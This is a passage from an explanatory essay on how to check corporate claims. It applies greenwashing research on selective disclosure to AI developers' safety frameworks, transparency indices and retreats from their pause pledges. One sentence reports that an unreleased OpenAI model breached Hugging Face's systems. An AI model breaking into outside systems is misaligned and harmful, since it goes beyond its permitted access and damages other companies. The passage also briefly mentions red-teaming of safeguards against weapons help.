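Safety frameworks contain the claims that most need this test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes twelve frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The quoted version of Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology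 and chemistry is "meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

Both definitions specify the danger and who might cause it. OpenAI's is somewhat easier to check because it gives a point of comparison. But neither specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", which matters most in close cases. For example, OpenAI once described pre-safeguard versions of its deep research tool as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", but an outsider has no way to tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

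The table compares OpenAI's threshold with an invented quantitative one. For a threshold, the fourth question becomes "What result would show that a model has crossed it?"

| Question | OpenAI's "High" threshold | Invented quantitative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Novices with the model complete a harmless practice task at least twice as often as novices without it |
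| About which system? | Any model the framework covers | The release version, with safeguards off |
| Measured how? | Against the tools of 2021; the definition names no test | A randomized trial with 200 novices, half of them limited to the tools of 2021 |
| What result would show a crossing? | None stated | A success rate at least double that of the other group |

The quantitative version is much easier to check, but it isn't obviously a better guide to danger. It would cover a model that raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, but not one that raised it from 40% to 70%. Developers who prefer qualitative thresholds have a point, because a company that commits to a badly chosen number may end up guarding against the wrong risks. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, says that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of how to assess these risks is "nascent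 and evolving".

Critics reply that flexible wording lets a company decide what counts as dangerous after it has seen the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies, recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic had by then issued a new version of its framework, which the index also criticizes for weakening the company's pause commitments. The index recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise asks its signatories for risk tiers that "are measurable".

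A framework with numeric thresholds can still be weak. METR names xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, as the two companies whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But xAI's framework only describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. The institute gave xAI a failing grade and gave Anthropic, whose thresholds are qualitative, the highest grade of the nine.

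A developer should still say before each test what result would cross the threshold, even if the science is too immature to fix one number in a policy for years. The developer could keep the threshold in words, publish a pass mark for each new test, and explain any change. Before marking a threshold as uncheckable, a reader should look in the model's system card, which may contain the test and pass mark missing from the policy.

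### Precise claims that are false

In the EU study, 13 of the 96 clear claims were inaccurate. A detergent company advertised "100% recycled plastic bottles", but its own website gave the recycled share as 50%. A refrigerator advertised as having "the highest energy class" had an A++ label, one step below the top. Precise wording made both errors easy to find, but a classifier that scores claims by how specific they are would have approved both.

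Companies can also learn which wording a classifier scores well. Bingler and colleagues cite research by Sean Cao and others showing that firms adjust their wording to suit the algorithms that analyze their reports, and give this as a reason not to rely on keywords. ClimateBERT has the same weakness once companies know how it classifies text, because adding a figure to a paragraph is easier than cutting emissions. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this, since they can have their own models revise a system card until it meets any published checklist.

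The four questions are open to the same abuse. A developer could name a system, a test and a failing result, but choose a test that no model would fail. One way to catch this is to ask whether an older model, or the same model with its safeguards off, has failed the test.

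## Finding what a company has left out

A company can word a claim precisely, back it with a fair test and still mislead people by leaving out something worse. To find what is missing, a reader needs a list of what the company could have published and some idea of how much each item matters. Environmental researchers have combined the two in a single score.

### A score for selective disclosure

Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou used the score in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), a study of how large companies report on the environment. It subtracts one share from another:

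Score = share of relevant items disclosed − share of total environmental damage those items cause

An "item" here is a pollutant that the company releases or a natural resource it uses up. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad that releases 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them. The railroad has disclosed 22 ÷ 27 = 0.81 of its items, so it looks very open. But those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The five it left out, which might include ammonia and methane, cause the other 49%.

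If every pollutant did the same damage, the two shares would be equal and the score would be zero. A positive score means the pollutants the company published are, on average, less harmful than the ones it left out. On average, each pollutant the railroad published causes about 2.3% of the damage, and each one it left out causes about 9.8%.

The score can come close to 1 or −1. A company that published 99 of 100 items would score 0.98 if the missing item did 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. It would score −0.98 if it published only that item.

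The figures come from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental impacts and sells the results. Trucost divides a company's revenue among 464 industries. For each industry, it uses government pollution registries and economic models to estimate how much of each pollutant companies release per dollar of revenue. It then multiplies each quantity by the estimated harm per unit, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. It also searches the company's reports and website to see which items the company has disclosed. Only a number that covers worldwide operations counts, so a company that admits to releasing arsenic into rivers without saying how much gets no credit.

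The company therefore controls neither the list of items nor their weights, so it can't improve its score by deciding that arsenic is irrelevant to its business.

### Which companies disclosed more fairly

*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) covers 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. Its main result is that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed more fairly than cleaner ones. The paper's explanation is that regulators and campaigners watch dirty companies more closely, so although these companies may have more to gain from greenwashing, they are more likely to get caught.

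In the working paper, the average score was −0.10, so the typical company wasn't hiding its worst items behind harmless ones. Scores ranged from −0.94 to 0.63, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.23. A company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored about 0.10 lower, a moderate difference equal to roughly a third of the railroad's score.

Exposure to other countries also seemed to help. Companies with shares on a foreign stock exchange averaged −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the rest. Companies from countries with closer international ties also scored lower, although this result disappeared under one alternative statistical method. Neither the number of environmental groups in a country nor its civil liberties made a detectable difference alone, but both strengthened the tendency of damaging companies to disclose more fairly, which fits the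 scrutiny explanation.

The study's method for identifying damaging companies has a weakness. Trucost estimates pollution from revenue, so two steelmakers with the same sales look equally dirty even if one has much cleaner furnaces. "Worse performance" therefore mostly means having more business in dirty industries. In some of those industries a single item dominates, so a cement producer, for example, can get a very low score by publishing only its greenhouse gas emissions. The study adjusts for company size and broad industry, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The study is good evidence that conspicuously dirty businesses disclose differently, but weaker evidence about differences between good and bad companies in the same business.

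### What the score misses

If the railroad halved its releases of all 27 pollutants, its score would stay at 0.30. It would still disclose 22 of them, and those 22 would still account for 51% of the smaller total. The score measures how representative a company's disclosures are, so a company that pollutes heavily can still get a good score by disclosing its pollution fairly.

Scores of zero are also ambiguous, as the table shows.

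| Company | Share of items disclosed | Share of damage covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The railroad | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Publishes only the worst of 100 items | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

Marquis and Toffel count silence as zero because a company that publishes nothing creates no false impression of openness. They reran their analysis without the silent companies and got nearly identical results. The score is therefore reasonable for studying selective disclosure across thousands of firms, but a reader judging one company should look at both shares. The second share is usually more useful because it shows directly how much of the damage the company has accounted for.

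The score also can't show why an item is missing. Marquis and Toffel accept that some selective disclosure may be inadvertent, since managers have limited attention.

### Accurate reports of the wrong thing

A company can also be selective within a single item. Under the Department of Energy's programme for American utilities, a utility could report saving 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at one plant and leave out the 200,000 tonnes it had added at another.

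Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the utilities' reported reductions with their actual emissions. According to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE's voluntary climate registry program*, an early version of their study compared eight years of voluntary reports with the detailed fuel figures that utilities had to give a different federal agency, and found that emissions had increased at about 60% of the participating companies.

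The contrast with non-participants, whose emissions tended to fall, doesn't show that joining the programme made utilities pollute more. Utilities with growing emissions may have had more reason to want good publicity. Taking part was also not proof of greenwashing, since only about 60% of participants had rising emissions.

According to the Department of Energy's *guidelines for voluntary greenhouse gas reporting* (2006), 417 entities, including manufacturers, coal mines and landfills, had reported to the registry by the 2004 reporting year. In 2002 the president asked for changes to make the reports more accurate and easier to verify.

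An AI developer could do much the same as the utilities. It might report that a new filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests in its app, but not mention that the version it sells to other businesses has no filter. Readers can ask whether the figure covers everything the developer offers. This is harder to check than it was for the utilities, because outsiders have no compulsory record like the fuel figures to show how people use or misuse a model.

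### Why punishment can lead to silence

In Lyon and Maxwell's mathematical model, punishing companies for selective disclosure sometimes leads them to disclose nothing instead of disclosing more.

In the model, a company has two projects, each of which turns out either clean or dirty. The manager may or may not learn the results before reporting to the public, and can withhold a result but can't lie about it. Investors know the odds and draw conclusions from what is missing. If a company reports one clean project and nothing about the other, an activist group investigates. If it finds that the company hid a dirty project, it penalizes the company, for example with a boycott. It doesn't punish companies for being dirty or for saying nothing.

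A manager who knows that one project is clean and the other dirty can publish both results, only the good one (which is greenwashing), or neither. The table compares these options using invented figures. A clean project is worth $100 million, a dirty one is worth nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result in time. Investors expect 90% of the well-regarded company's projects to be clean, but only 20% of the poorly regarded company's. Amounts are the company's value in millions of dollars, minus the expected penalty.

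| Company | Expected penalty | Publish both | Publish only the good result | Publish neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well regarded | 0 | 100 | **182** | 164 |
| Poorly regarded | 0 | 100 | **111** | 22 |
| Well regarded | 50 | 100 | 140 | **155** |
| Poorly regarded | 50 | **100** | 70 | 22 |

Without a penalty, both companies do best by greenwashing. An expected penalty of $50 million, such as a 50% chance of losing $100 million, stops both. But the poorly regarded company then publishes everything, while the well-regarded one publishes nothing. Investors assume that the well-regarded company's unreported projects are probably fine, so staying silent does it little harm. They assume the worst about the other company, so it does better by proving that at least one of its projects is clean.

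Whether a company stays silent also depends on how well its manager knows its record. Once the penalty is large enough to rule out greenwashing, a company with mixed results stays silent if its chance of a clean project is above 1 ÷ (2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the manager knows each result. This threshold rises from 67% when θ is 0.5 to 91% when θ is 0.9, because investors find it harder to excuse silence when they believe the manager knows the results.

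Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage environmental management systems, which help a company keep track of its own impacts. A company may not want such a system because, in their model, better records would make its silence look worse. They cite Magali Delmas's finding that many American firms declined to adopt a common standard for these systems because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

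Some evidence fits the model. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies, including those not involved in the accident, on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. The finding that more damaging companies disclose more fairly also fits. But neither finding directly tests the prediction about silence, which assumes that activists leave silent companies alone. If campaigners or customers punished silence too, the well-regarded company would have less reason to stay silent.

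For AI, this suggests that critics should be careful about which developers they single out. If a developer publishes a detailed system card with one awkward gap and gets more criticism than a rival that published nothing, it may publish less next time. It also matters whether the developer ran the test. AI developers test their models extensively, so a claim to have no result is often hard to believe, but a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test. A useful disclosure rule would require developers to say which tests they did not run.

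### Greenhushing

Greenhushing, in which a company stays quiet about its good environmental work, is harder to study than greenwashing because a researcher has to find good deeds that nobody announced. Much of the evidence comes from asking managers. In interviews that Lyon and Maxwell cite, many managers worried that promoting their companies' efforts would look self-serving, and many said they did little or no promotion. Their worry has some basis, since activists attacked BP for advertising its work on global warming and gave less attention to Exxon, which for years loudly doubted climate change.

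Besides fearing activists, a company may play down its environmental spending because shareholders may regard it as a waste of their money. Kim and Cheng (2024) also look at investors in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, a study of American companies with poor environmental records, which face pressure to disclose but fear the financial consequences. They found support for an explanation based on financial materiality, meaning whether the information matters to the company's finances. A company might therefore be open about one environmental problem and silent about another for reasons that have little to do with which does more damage.

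Greenhushing matters to anyone judging AI developers because a developer that says little about safety may still be doing careful work. It may stay quiet because each published detail gives critics something to attack. An outsider can't credit that work without evidence, but shouldn't conclude that it doesn't exist.

### Counting what AI developers publish

AI's closest equivalent to Trucost's list of items is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment of the companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

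Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. Wan and colleagues gathered public information on the other six. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The final scores ran from 14 to 95.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined, but 55 of the 100 indicators they used in 2025 were new, and only nine stayed exactly the same. Some became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing a model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

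The companies changed too, with xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek included for the first time. In 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 only seven of the 23 that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Companies that submitted their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal things that outsiders would not have found. The drop in participation could therefore have lowered the average even if companies had kept publishing as much as before.

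Comparing only the companies that the index scored in both years helps somewhat, and seven of those nine scored lower in the second year. The most convincing evidence, however, is specific facts that companies have stopped publishing. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said how much data it had used for training. In 2025 neither company gave the same information for its newer model. Companies do disclose less on some points, but the 18-point fall is not a good measure of how much less.

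The index measures only the first share in the environmental formula, because it counts items without weighing them. A company earns as many points for disclosing its water use as for publishing its risk tests. The index also has the same problem as in the railroad example, since a developer could make its model twice as safe without gaining a point.

The individual indicators reveal more than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Selective disclosure would produce this pattern, which readers can see without using a formula.

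### Twenty items and three sets of weights

To apply the full formula to safety claims, a reader would first drop the indicators that have little to do with safety. These twenty remain useful:

- **Risks:** which risks the developer considered; the results of its own risk tests; the code and prompts needed to repeat them; who tested the model before release; which outside evaluators the developer hired.
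- **Safeguards:** what safeguards the model has; which risk each one addresses; how well they work; the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests; how the developer protects the model from theft.
- **Release and use:** the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable; the stages of release; how often the developer enforces its usage rules; misuse incidents; security incidents.
- **Accountability:** who reviews the model before release; the policy on whistleblowers; promises made to governments; legal protection for outside researchers; how outsiders can report flaws.

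Disclosure laws can add items to the list. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues report that governments in the United States, the EU and elsewhere have also required companies to write and disclose risk thresholds. Marking the items that a law requires shows which omissions may be offences.

Suppose a developer publishes 16 of the 20 items, or 80%. It leaves out the results of its own risk tests, how well its safeguards work, how it protects the model from theft, and how often it enforces its usage rules. Its score depends on how much of the total risk those four items represent. The table shows three ways to divide 100 points of risk.

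| Item | Equal weights | Test results matter most | Outside oversight matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests (missing) | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| How well safeguards work (missing) | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| Protection from theft (missing) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Enforcement of usage rules (missing) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The 16 published items together | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| **Score** | **0** | **0.40** | **−0.10** |

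The same disclosures can give the developer different scores, depending on the weights. With equal weights, the score is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. Someone who thinks test results matter most would give the developer 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, which is worse than the railroad. Someone who distrusts companies' own tests, and cares more about outside evaluators and whistleblowers, would give it 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 and conclude that it had disclosed the more important things.

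In principle, the weights could move the score anywhere from −0.20 to 0.80. The score also depends on how the list is divided into items. If someone split each of the four missing items into two, the developer would have published 16 of 24, and its score would fall from 0.40 to 0.27 although nothing about the developer had changed. This is a practical problem because the 2025 index split some of its old indicators and merged others.

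Researchers can argue about whether a ton of greenhouse gas does $31 of damage, but they can measure the gas in tons and study the harm it causes. AI has no agreed damage weights. Much of the concern is about rare disasters that haven't happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. It is also unclear how to measure a missing whistleblower policy and a missing biology test in the same unit.

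A single score for an AI developer would therefore mostly reflect the opinions of whoever chose the weights. It would be better to publish the list of missing items and try several sets of weights. If the developer looks selective under all of them, the criticism is fairly strong. If the result changes with the weights, as it does here, the score shouldn't appear in a headline. The list is useful either way, because a reader can ask the developer about a missing safeguard test without deciding how many points it is worth.

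### Secrets worth keeping

A scoring system that penalized developers for keeping dangerous details secret would encourage reckless disclosure. This applies to security as well as biology, since a full description of how a developer protects its model could help someone steal it.

But a developer can often disclose something useful without giving away the dangerous part. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures against model theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues believe that this much openness weakens security little, if at all. They note that Anthropic and Google earned the point even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. For a biology test, a developer can publish its pass mark and result and keep the prompts private. Even a bare result might help a would-be attacker choose which model to try, so in some cases a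 developer should give the details only to a government or an outside assessor. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, parts of which Anthropic redacted, shows one way of doing this.

The reason a company gives for secrecy also matters. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. That is a normal commercial reason, but it has nothing to do with public safety. Google gave both commercial and safety reasons for not revealing how much computing power it used, mentioning competitors and "bad actors" who might work out how its models are built. When a developer gives both, an outsider usually can't tell which one decided the matter.

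A reader can check whether security explains the gap by calculating the score twice, first counting the sensitive items as missing and then removing them from the list. Suppose the invented developer can legitimately keep its protection from theft secret. Without that item, it has published 16 of 19 items, or 84%. Under the weights that favour test results, those items cover 40 of the remaining 90 points, or 44%. The score is still 0.40, so security doesn't explain the gap. The developer would have to give a different reason for withholding the results of its safeguard tests.

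## Comparing what a company says with what it does

The selective disclosure score depends only on what a company publishes. To find out whether a company does what it says, researchers also need to measure its conduct. *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, by Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, reviewed 111 studies that quantified companies' greenwashing. Of these, 78 focused on decoupling, the gap between what a company says and what it does, and 23 focused on selective disclosure.

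### The most popular formula

Thirty of the 111 studies use a formula that Yu and co-authors published in 2020:

Score = standardized disclosure − standardized performance

One measure of greenwashing compares two ratings of a company. The data company Bloomberg rates how much the company publishes on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and another firm rates how well it does on them. To put the two ratings on the same scale, researchers subtract the average from each and divide by the standard deviation. They then subtract the performance score from the disclosure score and take a positive result as a sign of greenwashing.

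Suppose a mining company scores 55 for disclosure and 40 for performance. The table uses invented averages and standard deviations of 10 for disclosure and 20 for performance.

| Compared with | Average disclosure | Average performance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 40 | 50 | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 |
| Other mining companies | 55 | 40 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The company looks like a greenwasher compared with all companies but ordinary compared with other miners. Yu and co-authors noticed that scores depended heavily on industry, so they subtracted the industry average from each company's score, which would also bring this company's score to zero. Hardly any later studies did this. Most adjusted for industry in their statistical analysis instead, which can work for finding patterns across thousands of firms but doesn't help someone looking up a single company's score. Lublóy and colleagues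 recommend standardizing within each industry from the start, as two of the 30 studies did.

The score also depends on whose performance rating the researcher uses. Seventeen of the 30 studies used a rating that has passed through several owners (Asset4, then Thomson Reuters, then Refinitiv), and the rest used one of two others. Rating agencies often disagree about the same company, so a company can count as a greenwasher under one agency's rating and as honest under another's. The disclosure and performance ratings may also give different weights to topics such as pollution and boardroom rules. Yu and co-authors corrected for this difference, but only six of the 30 studies report doing so.

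Better ratings wouldn't fix the formula's other problem. Bloomberg gives credit for publishing information whether it is flattering or not, so a company that candidly publishes bad results gets a high disclosure score and a low performance score, which makes it look like a greenwasher. The formula can even flag one of the best performers, since a company 1.5 standard deviations above average in performance and 2 above average in disclosure would score 0.5.

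### Starting from an incident

The 111 studies contain 120 measures, because some studies use more than one. With all but nine of these measures, the researchers identify companies that may be greenwashing without finding an actual instance of it. The other nine measures start from an actual event.

Xia and co-authors compared companies' reports with official records of environmental penalties, and counted a company as a greenwasher if its report left out a penalty. An omission is persuasive evidence because the company knew about the penalty and chose what to report. But the method works only where companies can keep penalties quiet, and in countries with strict disclosure rules and a free press, nearly all penalties become public.

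Ghitti and co-authors looked for companies that had a high ESG rating for their industry and a recorded violation of environmental rules in the same year. They used the rating to represent the companies' promises, but it reflected past scandals in the media.

Other researchers use databases of controversies. The research firm RepRisk searches more than 100,000 public sources in 23 languages every day and excludes what companies publish about themselves. It recorded 15,039 cases of misleading communication between 2010 and 2021, about two-thirds of them environmental. Results depend heavily on how researchers search such a database. When the EU's financial markets regulator searched RepRisk's descriptions for the word "greenwashing", it found 257 controversies, but its experts found 630 by reading the descriptions. One study counted every kind of controversy, including insider dealing, which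 has nothing to do with greenwashing. Two others counted only marketing scandals and so missed a good deal of greenwashing.

Few studies use incidents, partly because ratings are more convenient. A researcher with two ratings can quickly calculate Yu's score for a large sample, while good records of incidents are scarce. The Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly* has named greenwashers every year since 2009, but its 2022 list had only nine companies. RepRisk charges for access, and its method is hard for outsiders to follow. The approach is also new, since eight of the nine studies date from 2022 or 2023. Incidents can be recorded only if somebody notices them, so a company that nobody watches will appear to have none.

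### Deeds an outsider can check

Yu's formula would work badly for AI developers because there are few of them and no agreed rating of their performance. Incidents are a better starting point because an outsider needs only to compare a promise with a later act.

Readers can compare when a company promised to test its models with when it did. Anthropic's original policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it finished one round in 2024 three days late, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A three-day delay matters little, and outsiders might never have known about it if Anthropic hadn't reported it. It would be far more serious for a developer to start selling a model before finishing the tests it promised, and launch dates are public.

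Promises to publish reports are even easier to check. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, so readers can see whether each one appears on time. It also publishes safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Readers can confirm that the announcement came before the deadline, but Anthropic itself judged whether the method was good enough.

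A company's lobbying may conflict with its public position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so a reader can compare the essay with the bills that Anthropic supports, opposes or tries to amend. A reader can also compare it with Anthropic's own practice. Amodei suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The shorter wait isn't necessarily hypocritical, because waiting alone puts a company at a greater disadvantage than waiting alongside its rivals, but it does show how much of the proposal Anthropic will adopt without a law.

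Outsiders can also use Xia's method to check whether a developer's own reports include incidents that other people know about. In 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published an account of the breach. An incident that affects another company is hard to hide, so the harder test is whether a developer also reports its internal incidents.

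### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security, public reporting and other matters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. Two people scored every company on every indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

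The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Companies scored especially low on protecting model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives the data company Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another.

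Despite its title, the study provides little evidence of what companies did. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own published documents and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They did this partly for fairness, since each company then controls its own score. As a result, they mostly compared each promise with the company's later statements about it. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero.

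Some points were also easy to earn. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule.

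The study is more useful for checking particular claims. Salesforce, for example, said it had met the commitment to reward people who report flaws, but it didn't say whether its reward scheme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues didn't give it the point. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

### How the pause pledges changed

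Several developers once promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if their safeguards fell behind. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so readers have reason to check the charge against the policies.

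Anthropic's case is the clearest. Its first policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, made the pledge conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if its precautions are weaker than those of competitors with such a model and it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies if even one rival is close behind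 and careless. Both also require knowledge of what rivals are doing in private, which the policy acknowledges Anthropic will often lack.

The stated reason is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.

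Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause, so Anthropic's harshest critics are not the only ones who read it that way.

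Anthropic has since softened the new wording. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had forced the decision. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without being certain that its rivals will. But its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan, so the delay is weaker evidence about what the company would do if slowing down were expensive.

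OpenAI had earlier made its requirements depend on competitors. In April 2025 it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. One risk is that, if every developer had such a clause, a single reckless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

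OpenAI has also slowed down. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it paused some of the work, Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). Later that month it paused frontier training more broadly and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. At the same time, the company was rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

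The case against Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to assess because Axios reports the reviewers' conclusion without giving the reviewers' reasons or quoting either company's old and new wording. A reader should compare the versions before repeating the accusation.

### Good faith or retreat

A company should change its policy when it learns something new about AI risk, so a change by itself proves nothing. The timing is more informative, and a company that relaxes a rule just before the rule would constrain it deserves suspicion. In May 2025 Anthropic put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into effect for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers were more likely to come from large numbers of users tricking the model than from theft.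 That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

The timing of the 2026 change is also awkward. On February 10, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing fits Anthropic's explanation that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, but it fits equally well with the company trying to avoid a burdensome obligation that it saw coming.

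Readers can also check whether the company's reason is new. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had recognized from the start that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would help by then. It also had competitors in 2023. Between then and the announcement, it mainly learned that thresholds are hard to apply and that governments are slow. Those are good reasons to revise the policy, but a promise to pause regardless of what others do is most valuable when others don't pause.

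What replaces the old promise also matters. Anthropic added regular risk reports, outside review in some circumstances and published goals, and it keeps its old policies online, so outsiders can check more than before. It marks the changes in most of the recent versions, but not in 3.0, which was a complete rewrite and would have been hard to read with markings. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower them "simply because we are unable to achieve them", which is a good test for any developer's revisions.

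By these standards, Anthropic's 2026 change was a retreat, though an open one. The company announced and explained the change and accepted new duties, but it gave up the part of its pledge that could have required the greatest sacrifice. The public record doesn't settle whether it acted in good faith.

Readers can judge OpenAI's rewrite in a similar way. Its four conditions from 2025 apply only to changes it makes because of a competitor, but they are sensible tests for any loosening of a safety policy. A reader with a copy of the 2025 framework can check whether the new one requires less of a model at the "critical" level.

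## Checking the number behind a claim: lessons from carbon offsets

Companies often put a number on the good they have done. A forest owner may say a project saved 600 hectares, and an AI developer may say a new safeguard cut harmful answers by 70%. Both figures depend on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project or safeguard. Carbon offsets are the best-studied example of how baselines go wrong, because project operators stated their baselines in advance and researchers could later check many of them by satellite.

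### How a carbon credit is made

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions, and some used them to call products carbon neutral, which EU law no longer allows.

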